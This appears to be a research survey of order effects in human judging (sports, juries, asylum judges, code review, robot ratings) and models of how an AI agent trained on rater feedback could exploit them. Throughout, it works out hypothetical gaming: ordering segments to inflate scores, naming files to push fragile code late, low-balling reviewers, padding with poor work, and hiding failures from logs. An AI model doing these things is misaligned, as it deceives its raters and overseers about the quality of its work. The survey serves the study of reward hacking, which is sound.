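The Olympic result has a serious weakness, because the order of the gymnasts was not random. If gymnasts of similar ability tend to follow one another, high scores will follow high scores even if the judges score each routine independently. Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, avoided this problem by using only apparatus finals, where organisers draw lots for the order. They collected 1,434 routines from 18 major tournaments between 2009 and 2017. They also checked the draw and found that, on average, a gymnast's place in the final order was unrelated to their qualifying rank.

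In these finals, the previous gymnast's score had no detectable effect on the next gymnast's execution score. When the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next was on average 0.013 standard deviations lower, with an uncertainty range from about 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any real effect is probably tiny. Kurt Rotthoff also did not detect one in the 2009 World Championships. The laboratory findings may still hold when judges attend closely to similarity, but assimilation in real gymnastics scores now looks doubtful.

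*Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* reports a different pattern at the 2012 and 2016 Games, a contrast effect in which scores were higher after a poor dive and lower after a good one. The effects were mostly of medium size, according to the researcher's own summary in The Conversation, *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence*. Diving's governing body also lists a related bias for judges, in which a diver's previous dive influences the score for the same diver's next one. That bias would be closer to an agent's situation, since an agent produces both segments that a rater compares, whereas an athlete does not control how well the previous competitor does.

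### Juries that favour later contestants

In many contests, later contestants do better regardless of who came just before them. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, studied the Eurovision Song Contest and the World and European figure skating championships. The last Eurovision act had a 13% chance of winning between 1957 and 2003, compared with 6% for the first, according to newspaper figures quoted in Dean's *Important Eurovision research*. According to Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First*, the advantage appeared whether juries scored each contestant right after the performance or waited until the end.

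Eurovision in those years and skating competitions in their first round drew lots for the order. This rules out the explanation that better contestants get later places, but people may still perform better when they go later, a possibility Bruine de Bruin raised herself. A draw also gives everyone the same chance of a good slot without removing the bias.

Written material makes a cleaner test because it cannot improve before it is rated. In one study in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, people rated short stories in random order over two weeks, and their ratings became more positive as they went on. The same paper found that scores rose over 20 seasons of a television dance competition and that professors gave higher grades when they repeated a course. Those two results are harder to interpret because the dancers and the teaching may have improved.

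Joustra and colleagues found an advantage to performing later for women gymnasts but not for men. Each later place added 0.044 standard deviations to a woman's execution score, or about 0.3 between the first and last of eight finalists. For men the estimate was 0.006, indistinguishable from zero. Judges of women's routines can also deduct points for a lack of artistry, which may leave more room for bias. But the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance (p is about 0.1 on the published standard errors). Neither sex showed an order effect on the difficulty score, which depends on the moves performed and which gymnasts can contest.

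Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, point out that judges avoid extreme scores at the start of a series. Don Peters, head coach at the 1984 Olympics, explains in Journal of Young Investigators' *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (2017) that judges need to keep some points back for gymnasts who may do better later. Coaches know this and send their best gymnast last.

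The coaches' habit is a real case of people choosing an order to suit the judges. Coaches arrange a whole team and do so deliberately, but an agent could arrive at the same order by trial and error if raters scored its segments one at a time and held back high marks early on. A brilliant first segment would then score lower than it deserved.

Some experts favour the first item instead. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) studied the technical challenge in *The Great British Bake Off*, where judges rank dishes without knowing who made them. The judges favoured the first dish they tasted, as did judges on other English-speaking versions of the show. An agent that had learned which position song-contest juries favour would therefore choose the wrong position for these judges.

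### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied three groups of professionals who make one yes-or-no decision after another. In all three, a "yes" made the next "yes" less likely.

| Decision-makers | Sample | Change after a previous "yes" | How the study separates order from merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US asylum judges | 150,357 cases, 1985–2013 | 0.5 percentage points fewer grants overall, and 3.3 fewer in one subsample | Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges take them in order of filing |
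| Loan officers in India | 188 officers | 8 points fewer approvals when officers earned money for every approval | Experimenters shuffled the loan files and knew how good each loan was |
| Baseball umpires | 1.5 million pitches, 2008–2012 | 1.5 points fewer strikes | Measurements show where each pitch went |

The asylum result is often reported as 3.3 points, including in Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46*, which describes that figure as the upper limit. It comes from 23,990 cases, according to Chen, Moskowitz and Shue's 2015 slides, and the average effect over all cases is about a sixth as large. The 8-point effect among loan officers, reported in Chicago Booth Review's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*, also comes from the condition that gave them the least reason to be accurate. The effect was much weaker among officers who earned more for good decisions.

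Chen and colleagues used better controls than most sports research does. An asylum judge might approve fewer people after an approval because weaker cases happened to arrive, so they also adjusted for how often other judges in the same court had recently said yes. They had a tighter control for the umpires, because they could compare pitches that crossed the plate at the same place. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the right call is less obvious.

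The cause is less certain. Chen and colleagues favour the *gambler's fallacy*, the mistaken belief that chance alone should break up a run of similar results. A judge who has just granted asylum would expect the next case to be weaker before opening the file. With a contrast effect, the judge would open the file and find it weak compared with the last one. Both lead to the same decisions, so Chen and colleagues checked whether an especially strong previous case had more influence than one that was barely good enough. It should if contrast is the cause, but they found no such difference for the judges or the loan officers. They do not rule contrast out, because they could not measure the quality of the previous case perfectly.

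For a rater working through a queue of episodes, either bias would mostly add noise to training, since an agent rarely controls which episode comes before its own. Umpires are more like a reviewer who follows a single agent, because successive pitches usually come from the same pitcher. If such reviewers share the umpires' habit, each approval an agent receives may slightly reduce its chance of getting the next, especially on borderline requests, whereas commitment effects would increase that chance.

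### From a small "yes" to a larger one

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two classic experiments on commitment, which tested what became known as the *foot-in-the-door* technique for winning favours. In the first, they phoned women in California and asked them to answer a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked the women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list the products there. Of the women first asked about soap, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request.

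In the second study, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put up a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, but 76% agreed if another researcher had asked them two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Asking people first to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful raised agreement to nearly half, even though the petition involved a different subject and a different action. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour begin to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

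Later experiments found a much smaller foot-in-the-door effect. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the results of the first 15 years of research and concluded that the effect was real but small. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite one. Timing and who makes the request explain part of this variation. In 1999 Tanya Chartrand and colleagues showed that the technique can backfire when the same person makes the second request immediately after the first. An agent that asks its reviewer to approve one thing and, a minute later, something bigger is in much the same position.

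In the *low-ball* procedure, people agree to a request before learning of a drawback. In 1978 Robert Cialdini and colleagues invited students to take part in an experiment that began at seven in the morning. Of the students told the time at the start, 31% agreed, compared with 56% of those told only after they had first said yes, most of whom turned up. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jerry Burger and Tina Caputo concluded that the procedure reliably increases compliance. Earlier work by Burger and Richard Petty suggests that the same person has to make both requests, which points to a feeling of obligation towards that person rather than a lasting attachment to the task.

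A coding agent could low-ball a reviewer without intending to. It might get approval for a quick fix and then report halfway through that the fix requires rewriting a whole module. The reviewer may let it continue because they have already agreed, or because half the work is done and stopping would waste it.

But agreeing to a request is different from rating work. There is no objectively right answer about whether to put a sign on your own lawn, and the people in these experiments never had to say how good anything was. A reviewer might feel obliged to let an agent carry on and still give the finished work a low score. Agreeing and rating become the same thing if a developer uses acceptance itself as the training signal, for example by rewarding a coding agent whenever someone merges its changes. The agent would then benefit from the reviewer's compliance alone.

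### Rating one's own choice

Workplace appraisals are closer to the situation of a reviewer who approved an agent's plan and later has to rate the result. In 1988 David Schoorman studied the ratings of 354 clerical employees in a large public organisation. Supervisors who had taken part in hiring or promoting someone and had supported the choice later gave that person higher ratings than supervisors who had no part in the decision. Supervisors who had taken part but opposed the choice gave lower ratings.

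A commitment effect would produce this pattern, but it could also arise without bias. A supervisor who supported a candidate may have noticed real strengths, and may later have given that person more help or better assignments. A 1982 experiment by Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman addresses this objection. Some participants chose whom to promote, and others learned that someone else had chosen. All then read that the promoted employee had done badly. Those who had made the choice rated the employee more favourably, although both groups had seen the same record.

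The experiment supports the claim that an earlier decision leads to a more generous rating, at least for people playing the role of a manager. It doesn't show how large the bias would be for an experienced reviewer who can test the code. Choosing an employee is also a more personal and public commitment than clicking "approve plan". The comparison with agents would be stronger if someone had randomly assigned engineers to either approve a plan or simply receive it, then had them all review the same flawed result.

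Seeing an earlier performance can influence trained judges even if they never formally approved it. The psychologist Diane Ste-Marie showed gymnastics judges videos of routines and brought them back several days later. According to the Journal of Young Investigators, she concluded that what judges see in the qualifying round may bias their decisions in the final. This is an effect of memory, though, and it could occur in judges who have no wish to defend an earlier verdict.

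Expectations can also affect what an evaluator chooses to check. In a second set of experiments, Haar had people question simulated students and then grade them. Participants asked harder questions when they expected a student to do well. This tendency was weaker by the end of the exam, so the students' answers seem to have partly corrected the participants' expectations. For an agent, a good reputation might therefore bring tougher tests as well as more trust.

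### A file's place in a code review

Software developers review one another's changes before adding them to a project, and many now review changes that agents wrote. The usual tools list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied whether the order of files affects what reviewers notice. The effect they studied is mostly one of attention, not contrast or commitment, but it is among the few order effects measured in expert review of technical work.

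In 219,476 sets of changes from 138 open-source Java projects, files that appeared later received fewer comments. This remained true after adjustment for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test, which matters because test files often sort late and attract fewer comments anyway. Such records can't fully separate the effect of position from that of content, because files are listed alphabetically and certain kinds tend to fall in certain places.

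The second part of the study was an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Everyone reviewed the same five files. Two contained a bug, and one of these, chosen at random, came first and the other last. One bug was a missed special case in a discount rule, and the other was a missing "break" statement, which makes a program run on into code it should skip.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
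|---|---|---|
| Missed special case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the first row shows a reliable difference, with 64% lower odds of finding the bug when its file came last. Later work sometimes cites this figure as if it applied to bugs in general. The difference in the second row is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance. Participants also had the first file on screen for longer, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. Most of them said afterwards that position had not affected whether they found the bugs.

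Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for consequences of file order in the later history of 182 projects. Among files that developers soon changed again, the share whose new change was part of a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. The relationship is very weak, and position may not be the cause, because only large sets of changes have a thirtieth file. The number of files had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of getting a comment by about 9%.

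Comments were a poor sign of quality. Rahman and colleagues found that files that later needed bug fixes had been slightly more likely to receive comments in the original review. Reviewers may have sensed which files were risky without finding the faults. A developer who rewarded an agent for receiving few comments would be rewarding it partly for the position and number of its files.

An agent that creates new files usually names them too, and the names determine the order in which the reviewer sees them. Fregnan and colleagues moved their faulty files between first and last place by renaming them. Training on reviewers' approval could therefore favour names that put fragile code near the end, if the agent's naming varies enough for some names to get more approval than others. For this to happen, the reviewer only has to be less careful by the fifth file, and doesn't need a biased opinion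 of the code.

### How firm the evidence is for trained judges

The best-supported finding about trained judges is that making one decision can slightly reduce the chance of making the same decision next time. It appeared in three professions under fairly strict controls, but it is still unclear whether it is a contrast effect. There is also good evidence that reviewers comment less on later files, but the evidence that they find fewer bugs there comes mainly from one experiment, and from only one of the two bugs it tested. Late contestants often have an advantage, though not in every contest, and it may be partly due to differences in their performances.

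There is little evidence of assimilation among trained judges, because the largest study with a random order found none. There is even less evidence of commitment when experts judge quality, which is the case that matters most for agents. Many experiments on favours show that an early "yes" can lead to a later one, but they involve no expert judgment of quality. The appraisal studies that do involve ratings are few and concern employees. An agent that seeks early approval might benefit from it, but nobody yet knows by how much, or whether the benefit would remain once a reviewer tests the finished work.

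## Mathematical models of the best order for a biased rater

Experiments on people have given conflicting results about whether openings or endings count for more, and by how much. Researchers can use a mathematical model to calculate, for a given bias, which order of work earns the highest rating, how much an agent gains from using that order, and whether worse work can then be rated above better work. They can't use it to settle which bias people have. Most of these models come from research on services such as concerts and spa treatments, whose designers want customers to remember the experience fondly.

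### The same work with two different scores

Suppose an episode has six segments, and the rater's overall score is a weighted average of their quality. In order of viewing, the weights are 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, so the last segment counts three times as much as the first. (These weights are made up for the example and do not come from measurements of people.) The agent produces two segments worth 1, two worth 4 and two worth 7. In rising order, they score

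$$0.10(1) + 0.10(1) + 0.15(4) + 0.15(4) + 0.20(7) + 0.30(7) = 4.9$$

Ordered from best to worst, the same six segments score 3.1. A rater who weighted them equally would give 4.0 in either order. A weaker agent, whose best two segments are worth 6 instead of 7, can also raise its score by changing the order.

| Segments in order of viewing | Average quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4, 4, 7, 7 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
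| 1, 1, 4, 4, 6, 6 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 7, 7, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 6, 6, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

The weaker agent in rising order scores 1.3 points higher than the stronger agent in falling order. If the rater chose between those two episodes by the logistic rule usually assumed in reward modelling, they would pick the worse one 79% of the time.

Rising order is the best possible order for this rater because of the *rearrangement inequality*, which states that the sum of the products of two lists of numbers is largest when both lists run in the same order and smallest when they run in opposite orders. The proof needs only one swap. Take two positions with weights $w < w'$, and suppose the better segment, of quality $q$, sits in the lighter position while the worse one, of quality $q'$, sits in the heavier. Exchanging them changes the score by

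$$(w' - w)(q - q')$$

which is positive. An order can therefore be the best one only if no such pair is left. The same rule covers other biases. A rater with a primacy bias, whose weights fall from first to last, gives the highest score to falling order, and a rater who weights both ends heavily favours an episode with its best work at both ends.

The gain from a good order depends on how uneven the weights and the work are. With $n$ segments and average quality $\bar q$, the rating exceeds the plain average by

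$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\left(q_i - \bar q\right)$$

If every segment is equally good, the gain from reordering is zero for any weights. An agent with a mixed record has the most to gain, as in the belief-adjustment model.

Roels (2019), in *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services*, writes the peak–end rule as a weighted average of the best moment and the last one. The paper calls the rule deceptive as a guide to design because it implies that all orders with the same ending are equally satisfying. A rater who followed the rule exactly would score an episode of five segments worth 1 and a final one worth 7 as high as the agent's best order in the table, so the agent would have no reason to do the first five segments well.

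### A rater whose standards adapt

Models with fixed weights leave out contrast effects. *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay* (Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels, 2016) models both contrast and forgetting. The customer judges each moment against a reference level that moves towards what they have recently experienced (*acclimation*), and gradually forgets each moment (*memory decay*).

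Roels gives a version of the model in discrete steps. In its simplest form, with $x_t$ the quality of segment $t$ and $r_t$ the reference level when that segment starts, the reference level moves by

$$r_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\,r_t$$

and the remembered score after $T$ segments is

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^{\,T-t}\,(x_t - r_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speed of acclimation, from 0 (the standard never moves) to 1 (the standard is whatever came last), and $\delta$ is the share of a memory that survives each step. A good segment therefore adds to the score when it happens and raises the standard for everything that follows.

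Collecting the terms that contain each $x_t$ turns this back into a weighted sum. A segment $k$ places before the end has the weight

$$w_k = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)^k - (1-\delta)\,\delta^k}{\alpha - (1-\delta)}$$

as long as $\alpha$ and $1-\delta$ differ. If the rater never forgets ($\delta = 1$), this reduces to $(1-\alpha)^k$. If the rater's standards never move ($\alpha = 0$), it reduces to $\delta^k$. Both are positive and grow steadily towards the end of the episode, so each effect alone makes rising order the best.

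Together they can produce a different order, because some of the weights become negative. The weights and the best order for eight segments of quality 1 to 8, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.8$, are as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.127 | −0.149 | −0.166 | −0.169 | −0.133 | −0.010 | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| Best segment to put there | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

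A negative weight means that better work in that position lowers the final rating. The pleasure of a good early segment has mostly faded by the end, but the higher standard it set makes later segments disappointing, and the rater remembers those better. Very early segments do slightly less harm because the standard has had time to adjust again.

This is why Das Gupta and colleagues find that short experiences should rise steadily and long ones should be U-shaped, starting fairly well, dipping in the middle and rising steeply at the end. In the example, the U appears from six segments onwards. The U shape matters less than its prominence in the literature might suggest. If the reference level starts at zero, the U-shaped order scores 7.93, plain rising order 7.78 and falling order −2.86. An agent that had only learned to save its best work for last would therefore get nearly all of the gain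 over falling order.

The U starts with good segments even though these raters have no primacy bias. The agent has to put those segments somewhere, and the start is the least harmful of the places left. Roels shows that the U disappears if the designer can choose each segment's quality freely within a fixed total budget, acclimation and memory decay are the only two effects, and extra quality brings diminishing returns. Quality should then rise throughout, relative to the customer's current standard. An agent with limited effort would therefore do weak work early and concentrate its effort on the end.

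Roels adds *satiation*, where repeated good experiences bring less and less pleasure, and finds that the best order can then include several low points that act as intermissions. Satiation seems more relevant to concerts than to code review. Primacy would be more useful here, but Roels knew of no formal model of optimal design that included it. The models therefore favour strong endings partly because of which effects their designers included.

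### Poor work as a backdrop

If some weights are negative, an agent that can choose which work to show has a reason to include bad work. Suppose the rater above watches five segments, which the agent picks from the eight. Showing the best five in rising order (4, 5, 6, 7, 8) scores 8.70. Showing 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 scores 9.64, although the total quality is 21 instead of 30, because the three poor segments keep the rater's standard low until the two good ones appear.

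Li, Dai and Qi (2021), in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*, prove a general version of this result. If the experience is long enough, the best selection takes some of the highest-value activities and some of the lowest, and skips those in between. With equal memory for all activities, this happens once the total length exceeds

$$T_0 = \frac{\ln\omega - \ln\alpha}{\omega - \alpha}$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of forgetting and $\alpha$ the rate of acclimation, both now in continuous time. For rates of 0.2 and 0.5, $T_0$ is about 3 units of time. Anything that happens earlier than that before the end has a negative weight, so an experience shorter than $T_0$ has no room for useful bad work.

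Their main subject is where to put the single best activity. In the model of Das Gupta and colleagues, it belongs at the beginning or the end, but studies of real programmes often find that somewhere in between is better. For example, Michael Jackson sang "Billie Jean", one of his most popular songs, second of five at the 1993 Super Bowl. Li and colleagues explain such *interior peaks* by assuming that people forget the best activity more slowly than the others. They prove that an interior peak can never be optimal if people forget all activities at the same rate.

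Suppose there are three segments, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.8$ as before, the reference level starts at zero, and the rater never forgets the best segment. If the segments are worth 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0, rising order scores 3.87, but the order 0.1, 3.0, 2.9 scores 4.39. The rater will remember the best segment wherever it is placed, so the agent can put the second-best one last to keep it from being forgotten too. With segments worth 1, 2 and 3, doing this gains too little, and rising order scores 3.59 against 3.39 for the order 1, 3, 2. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tried many combinations of rates. Depending on which of their conditions held, an interior peak was optimal in about 88% to 100% of cases with the first set of values and about 11% to 29% with the second.

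When the best order puts the peak in the middle, a low point should come immediately before or after it. A weak segment just before the peak lowers the rater's expectations, so the peak is a pleasant surprise. A weak segment just after it lowers the rater's standard for the rest. A coding agent that learned this would follow an impressive fix with routine cleanup and finish with its second-best result.

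All of this depends on a strong assumption, which is that the rater cares only about the difference between the work and the current standard. Suppose instead that the rater subtracts half of the reference level, so that each moment counts as $x_t - \tfrac{1}{2}r_t$. The weights in the example become

$$\tfrac{1}{6}(0.8)^k + \tfrac{5}{6}(0.5)^k$$

which are all positive and rise steadily towards the end. Rising order is then best at any length, and bad work always costs the agent something. With these rates, a weight can become negative only if the rater subtracts more than 60% of the standard. Someone who checks an agent's work against a specification probably stays well below that, but someone who asks "Am I impressed?" may not.

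*Intertemporal Spillovers in Consumer Experiences*, an INSEAD working paper, reports mixed evidence for contrast in people's later ratings of films, books, tourist attractions and restaurants. It found that one activity can lower the rating of the next through contrast or raise it through assimilation. Both effects are stronger when the activities are similar and close together in time, as an agent's segments usually are. Where assimilation is the stronger effect, poor work lowers the ratings of neighbouring segments, so contrast no longer gives the agent a reason to include it. The paper also recommends saving the best activity when outcomes are uncertain, so that it can be used to recover from a bad outcome. An agent could do this by leaving an easy bug unfixed until something else has gone wrong.

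### How training could find these orders

An agent can find a good order without this mathematics, because training makes any higher-scoring order more common as long as the policy sometimes tries it. Six segments of three different qualities, two of each, have 90 distinct orders, but a policy can reach the best one by improving the order one exchange at a time. Starting from falling order in the first example, exchanging the first and last segments adds 1.2 points, and exchanging the second and fifth adds the remaining 0.6. When each position has a fixed weight, any order short of the best has at least one exchange that raises the score, so a learner that keeps small improvements cannot get stuck below the best order. Li and colleagues' model lacks this guarantee because its weights change when the peak moves.

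Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, nearly demonstrate the whole process in simulation. They gave each trajectory a single score that depended on its history. In one task, an agent earned points for entering a treasure zone only if it had already collected a key in another zone, but the recorded state showed only its position. They then trained reward models on these scores. In this task, a model that scored each step separately had a mean squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for models with memory.

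Early and colleagues then trained agents on the reward models with memory. On all five tasks, agents trained with the best design did nearly as well as those trained on the true scoring rule, or better. Agents that had the true rule but no information about the past did poorly. An agent therefore has to know what it has already done to choose an order that raises its score. A language-model agent can usually see its earlier steps, so it would meet that condition.

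The raters in this study were formulas, and visiting the key zone first was part of the task itself. But Early and colleagues point out that the same hidden memory could represent a person's mood or a bias in how they add up what they saw.

A reward-seeking agent would instead find good orders by reasoning about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests the hypothesis that training on outcomes is the main cause of such behaviour, since tracking what the grader wants reliably earns reward under almost any scoring rule. If the raters were replaced by ones who favour strong openings, an agent that had learned to finish strongly without reasoning about its grader would keep doing so until further training corrected it, while an agent that did reason about its grader could switch as soon as it learned who was judging.

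### What would keep training from finding them

Averaging enough ratings can reveal the effect of order even when individual ratings are noisy. Suppose ratings of the same episode vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 ratings of each order, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.28, so the gap of 1.8 points in the first example would be obvious, but a gap of 0.1 would be too small to detect. With 20,000 ratings of each order, the standard error falls to 0.02, and the smaller gap is clear too. The developers of large AI systems can collect that many ratings, and a reward model can combine what it learns from different tasks.

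Noise also hides improvements in quality. For the agent that shows its work from best to worst, raising its best two segments from 6 to 7 adds only 0.2 points to the rating, while reversing the order would add 1.8. If a developer relied on noise to hide the effect of order, the noise would hide the effect of better work first. Lee and colleagues found in their benchmark of simulated raters that training often went badly when the rater gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Early and colleagues' reward models were more robust. On most measures, at least 30% of the scores had to be swapped before the best design did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect scores.

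A bias that raters share differs from noise because it becomes clearer with more data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that standard training treats disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference, so it does not account for systematic shifts in the raters themselves.

Raters with opposite biases offer better protection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard preference model assumes that all raters judge in the same way, and that ignoring their differences can bias the reward. Suppose half the raters use the weights in the first example and the other half use them in reverse. Rising and falling order then both average 4.0, so the agent gains nothing by learning either. It can still gain, but by a different order, because the average weights are 0.20 for the first and last positions and 0.15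 for each of the four between. An agent that puts one of its best segments at each end scores 4.3, and one that puts its worst segments there scores 3.7. The possible gain falls from 1.8 points to 0.6.

Differences in degree between raters give much less protection. *The Design of Experiential Service Processes*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, tests the acclimation model on customers who adapt and forget at different rates. The order that suits the average rates is no longer always the best, but in numerical tests it remains a good approximation.

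An agent that can't reorder the parts of a task can still change how much effort it puts into each one. In the first example, a point of quality adds 0.30 to the rating in the last segment and 0.10 in each of the first two. An agent that makes both opening segments one point worse in order to make the last one a point better gains 0.1 in rating and loses a point of total quality. The dissertation similarly finds that services whose activities have a fixed order and length should give the later activities higher service levels. When the designer can change the length of activities, Das Gupta and colleagues find that a long experience should spend most of its time on the weakest ones, so that it improves more steeply at the end. Fixing the order of a coding agent's tasks would not stop it from rushing the early ones or lingering over dull ones.

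A reward model that scores each step alone also keeps out most order effects, but it cannot learn that a key has to come before the treasure, or that tests should come before deployment. Early and colleagues built their models with memory to solve that problem. A developer may have good reasons to adopt them, but models with memory can also learn the raters' order effects.

### Hiding work and ordering it

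The mathematics of order resembles that of hidden behaviour, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses. The rater in that study, who sees only part of a trajectory, such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the trajectory by its expected value. Standard training with unlimited data then learns this believed value, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true value, $G$. Each trajectory has an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

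$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a reference policy, raters overestimate it more and believe its value is at least as high. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less but its true value is lower. The central theorem covers cases where each state always produces the same observation. In these cases, if the policy that training prefers is not truly the best, it must show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best policy.

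In the paper's main example, an agent installs some software and can send error messages to a place where the rater will not see them. A failure that appears in the log costs 5 points, and a hidden one costs $5 + r$ because nobody can fix it promptly. A log with no message could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried, and the rater believes it hid one with probability $p_H$. The silent log then costs the agent $p_H(5+r)$ in the rater's eyes, so hiding pays when

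$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the rater has to be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure before the agent does better by being honest. But a very suspicious rater can also do harm when the installation is so likely to fail that the agent should stop. The rater will take stopping as a sign that the agent is hiding a failure, and training will favour a pointless attempt with full logging.

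The theorem's simple arithmetic also applies to ordering if one treats the weighted rating as the believed value and the plain average as the true value. In the first example, the weaker agent in rising order has a true value of 3.7 and a rating of 4.4, while the stronger agent in falling order has a true value of 4.0 and a rating of 3.1. The weaker agent therefore shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification relative to the stronger agent, even though the rater has watched every segment of both episodes.

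Complete logs would solve the hiding problem for a rater whose choices follow the true total value with some random error, but they would not solve the ordering problem. The paper cites an earlier proof that if such a rater sees everything, unlimited comparisons determine that value for every trajectory up to a constant. In the ordering problem, the rater already sees everything but adds it up unevenly. By the same proof, unlimited comparisons would then determine the uneven total, and training would learn the bias exactly. An auditor would also find nothing false or missing in the agent's record.

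If developers knew the uneven weights, they could in principle correct for them by fitting the weighted sum to the ratings, recovering the value of each segment and adding the values with equal weight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proposes a similar correction for hidden behaviour, using a model of what raters believe. It proves that small errors in that model cause only small errors in the result if the ratings contain enough information to identify the true values. A correction for order would be least precise for the segments that raters weighted least. In the first example, an error in the rating causes three times as large an error in the estimated quality of the first segment as in that of the last.

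## Studies of people rating robots, classifiers and chatbots

Only experiments can show whether people who rate machines have the biases assumed in mathematical models of what an agent could gain by exploiting them. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed people six videos of a robot arm in one of three orders. Those who saw the robot's failures last remembered it as much less competent than the others did, although all three groups had rated the individual videos about equally.

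### The same robot in three orders

The robot was supposed to collect parts for a small flat-pack table and deliver them to a worker. In two of the videos it delivered every part, in two it delivered some, and in two it delivered none. The worker would have been missing the same parts whatever the order of the videos.

Luebbers and colleagues recruited 54 people online, randomly assigned 18 to each order, and excluded one for failing attention checks. After each video, participants rated how competently the robot had performed in that video, from 1 to 7. After the last video, they played a short memory game, which separated the viewing from the final survey, and then rated the robot's overall competence.

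| Order of the videos | Average of the six interval ratings | Recalled rating |
|---|---|---|
| Failures first, successes last | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Successes at both ends, failures in the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| Successes first, failures last | 3.61 | 2.18 |

The average interval ratings did not differ reliably between groups. Only people who saw the failures last gave a recalled rating well below that average, with a gap of 1.4 points. They also trusted the robot less, at 2.59 on a four-question scale, compared with 3.68 and 3.65 in the other groups.

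Of the studies in which people rate a machine, this one comes closest to testing whether raters respond to order in a consistent direction. Participants were randomly assigned to see identical videos in different orders, and the final score resembles a holistic rating. The interval ratings make it unlikely that one group simply had harsher standards. Averaging them also comes close to the right answer here, which is why Luebbers and colleagues recommend it.

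In this experiment, however, only bad endings had a recency effect, lowering ratings by 1.4 points. Good endings did not raise ratings, whereas in the earlier example of a rater with fixed weights, a good ending raised the rating as much as a bad one lowered it. The peak–end rule fits better, if the robot's worst moment counts as the peak. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 7, a rater who averages the worst moment and the last one would give 4 to both orders that end in success and 1 to the order that ends in failure. The recalled ratings roughly follow this pattern, with smaller differences. Groups of 18 are too small to settle which formula is right, but an agent facing these raters would gain mainly by not ending on a failure, and little by improving steadily.

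The experiment found no primacy effect. People who saw the robot start with failures rated it about as highly as people who saw it start with a success, as long as it ended well. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Other limits make it hard to apply the result to agents doing long tasks. The videos were short, and Luebbers and colleagues chose a task in which anyone could see whether the robot had succeeded. People reviewing software often can't tell whether an agent has succeeded, so they may miss a fault in its last step and not lower its rating. Every participant had also rated each video before giving the final score. Item-by-item rating changed the order effect in both the court-case and the Frisbee experiments, so people who give only a holistic rating might behave differently.

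Some of the drop may also be sensible. A robot that starts well and then fails twice in a row looks as if it is breaking down, so someone deciding whether to trust it tomorrow has reason to give its latest work more weight. This reason applies less to the recalled rating in the table, because participants judged the statement "Sawyer was competent at completing its tasks", which is about what the robot (a Sawyer arm) had already done.

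### One error in fourteen images

A much larger experiment found a weaker effect of timing. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues asked 364 people to work with an image classifier. Some imagined they were military operators looking for threats, and others that they were moderators protecting teenagers on social media. For each of 14 images, participants saw the classifier's label, said whether they agreed with it, and then learned the correct answer.

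Most participants saw the classifier make one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake came on the first image, the last, or a random one in between, and was either severe or mild. The rest saw no mistakes. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

| | Error first | Error last | Error at random | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
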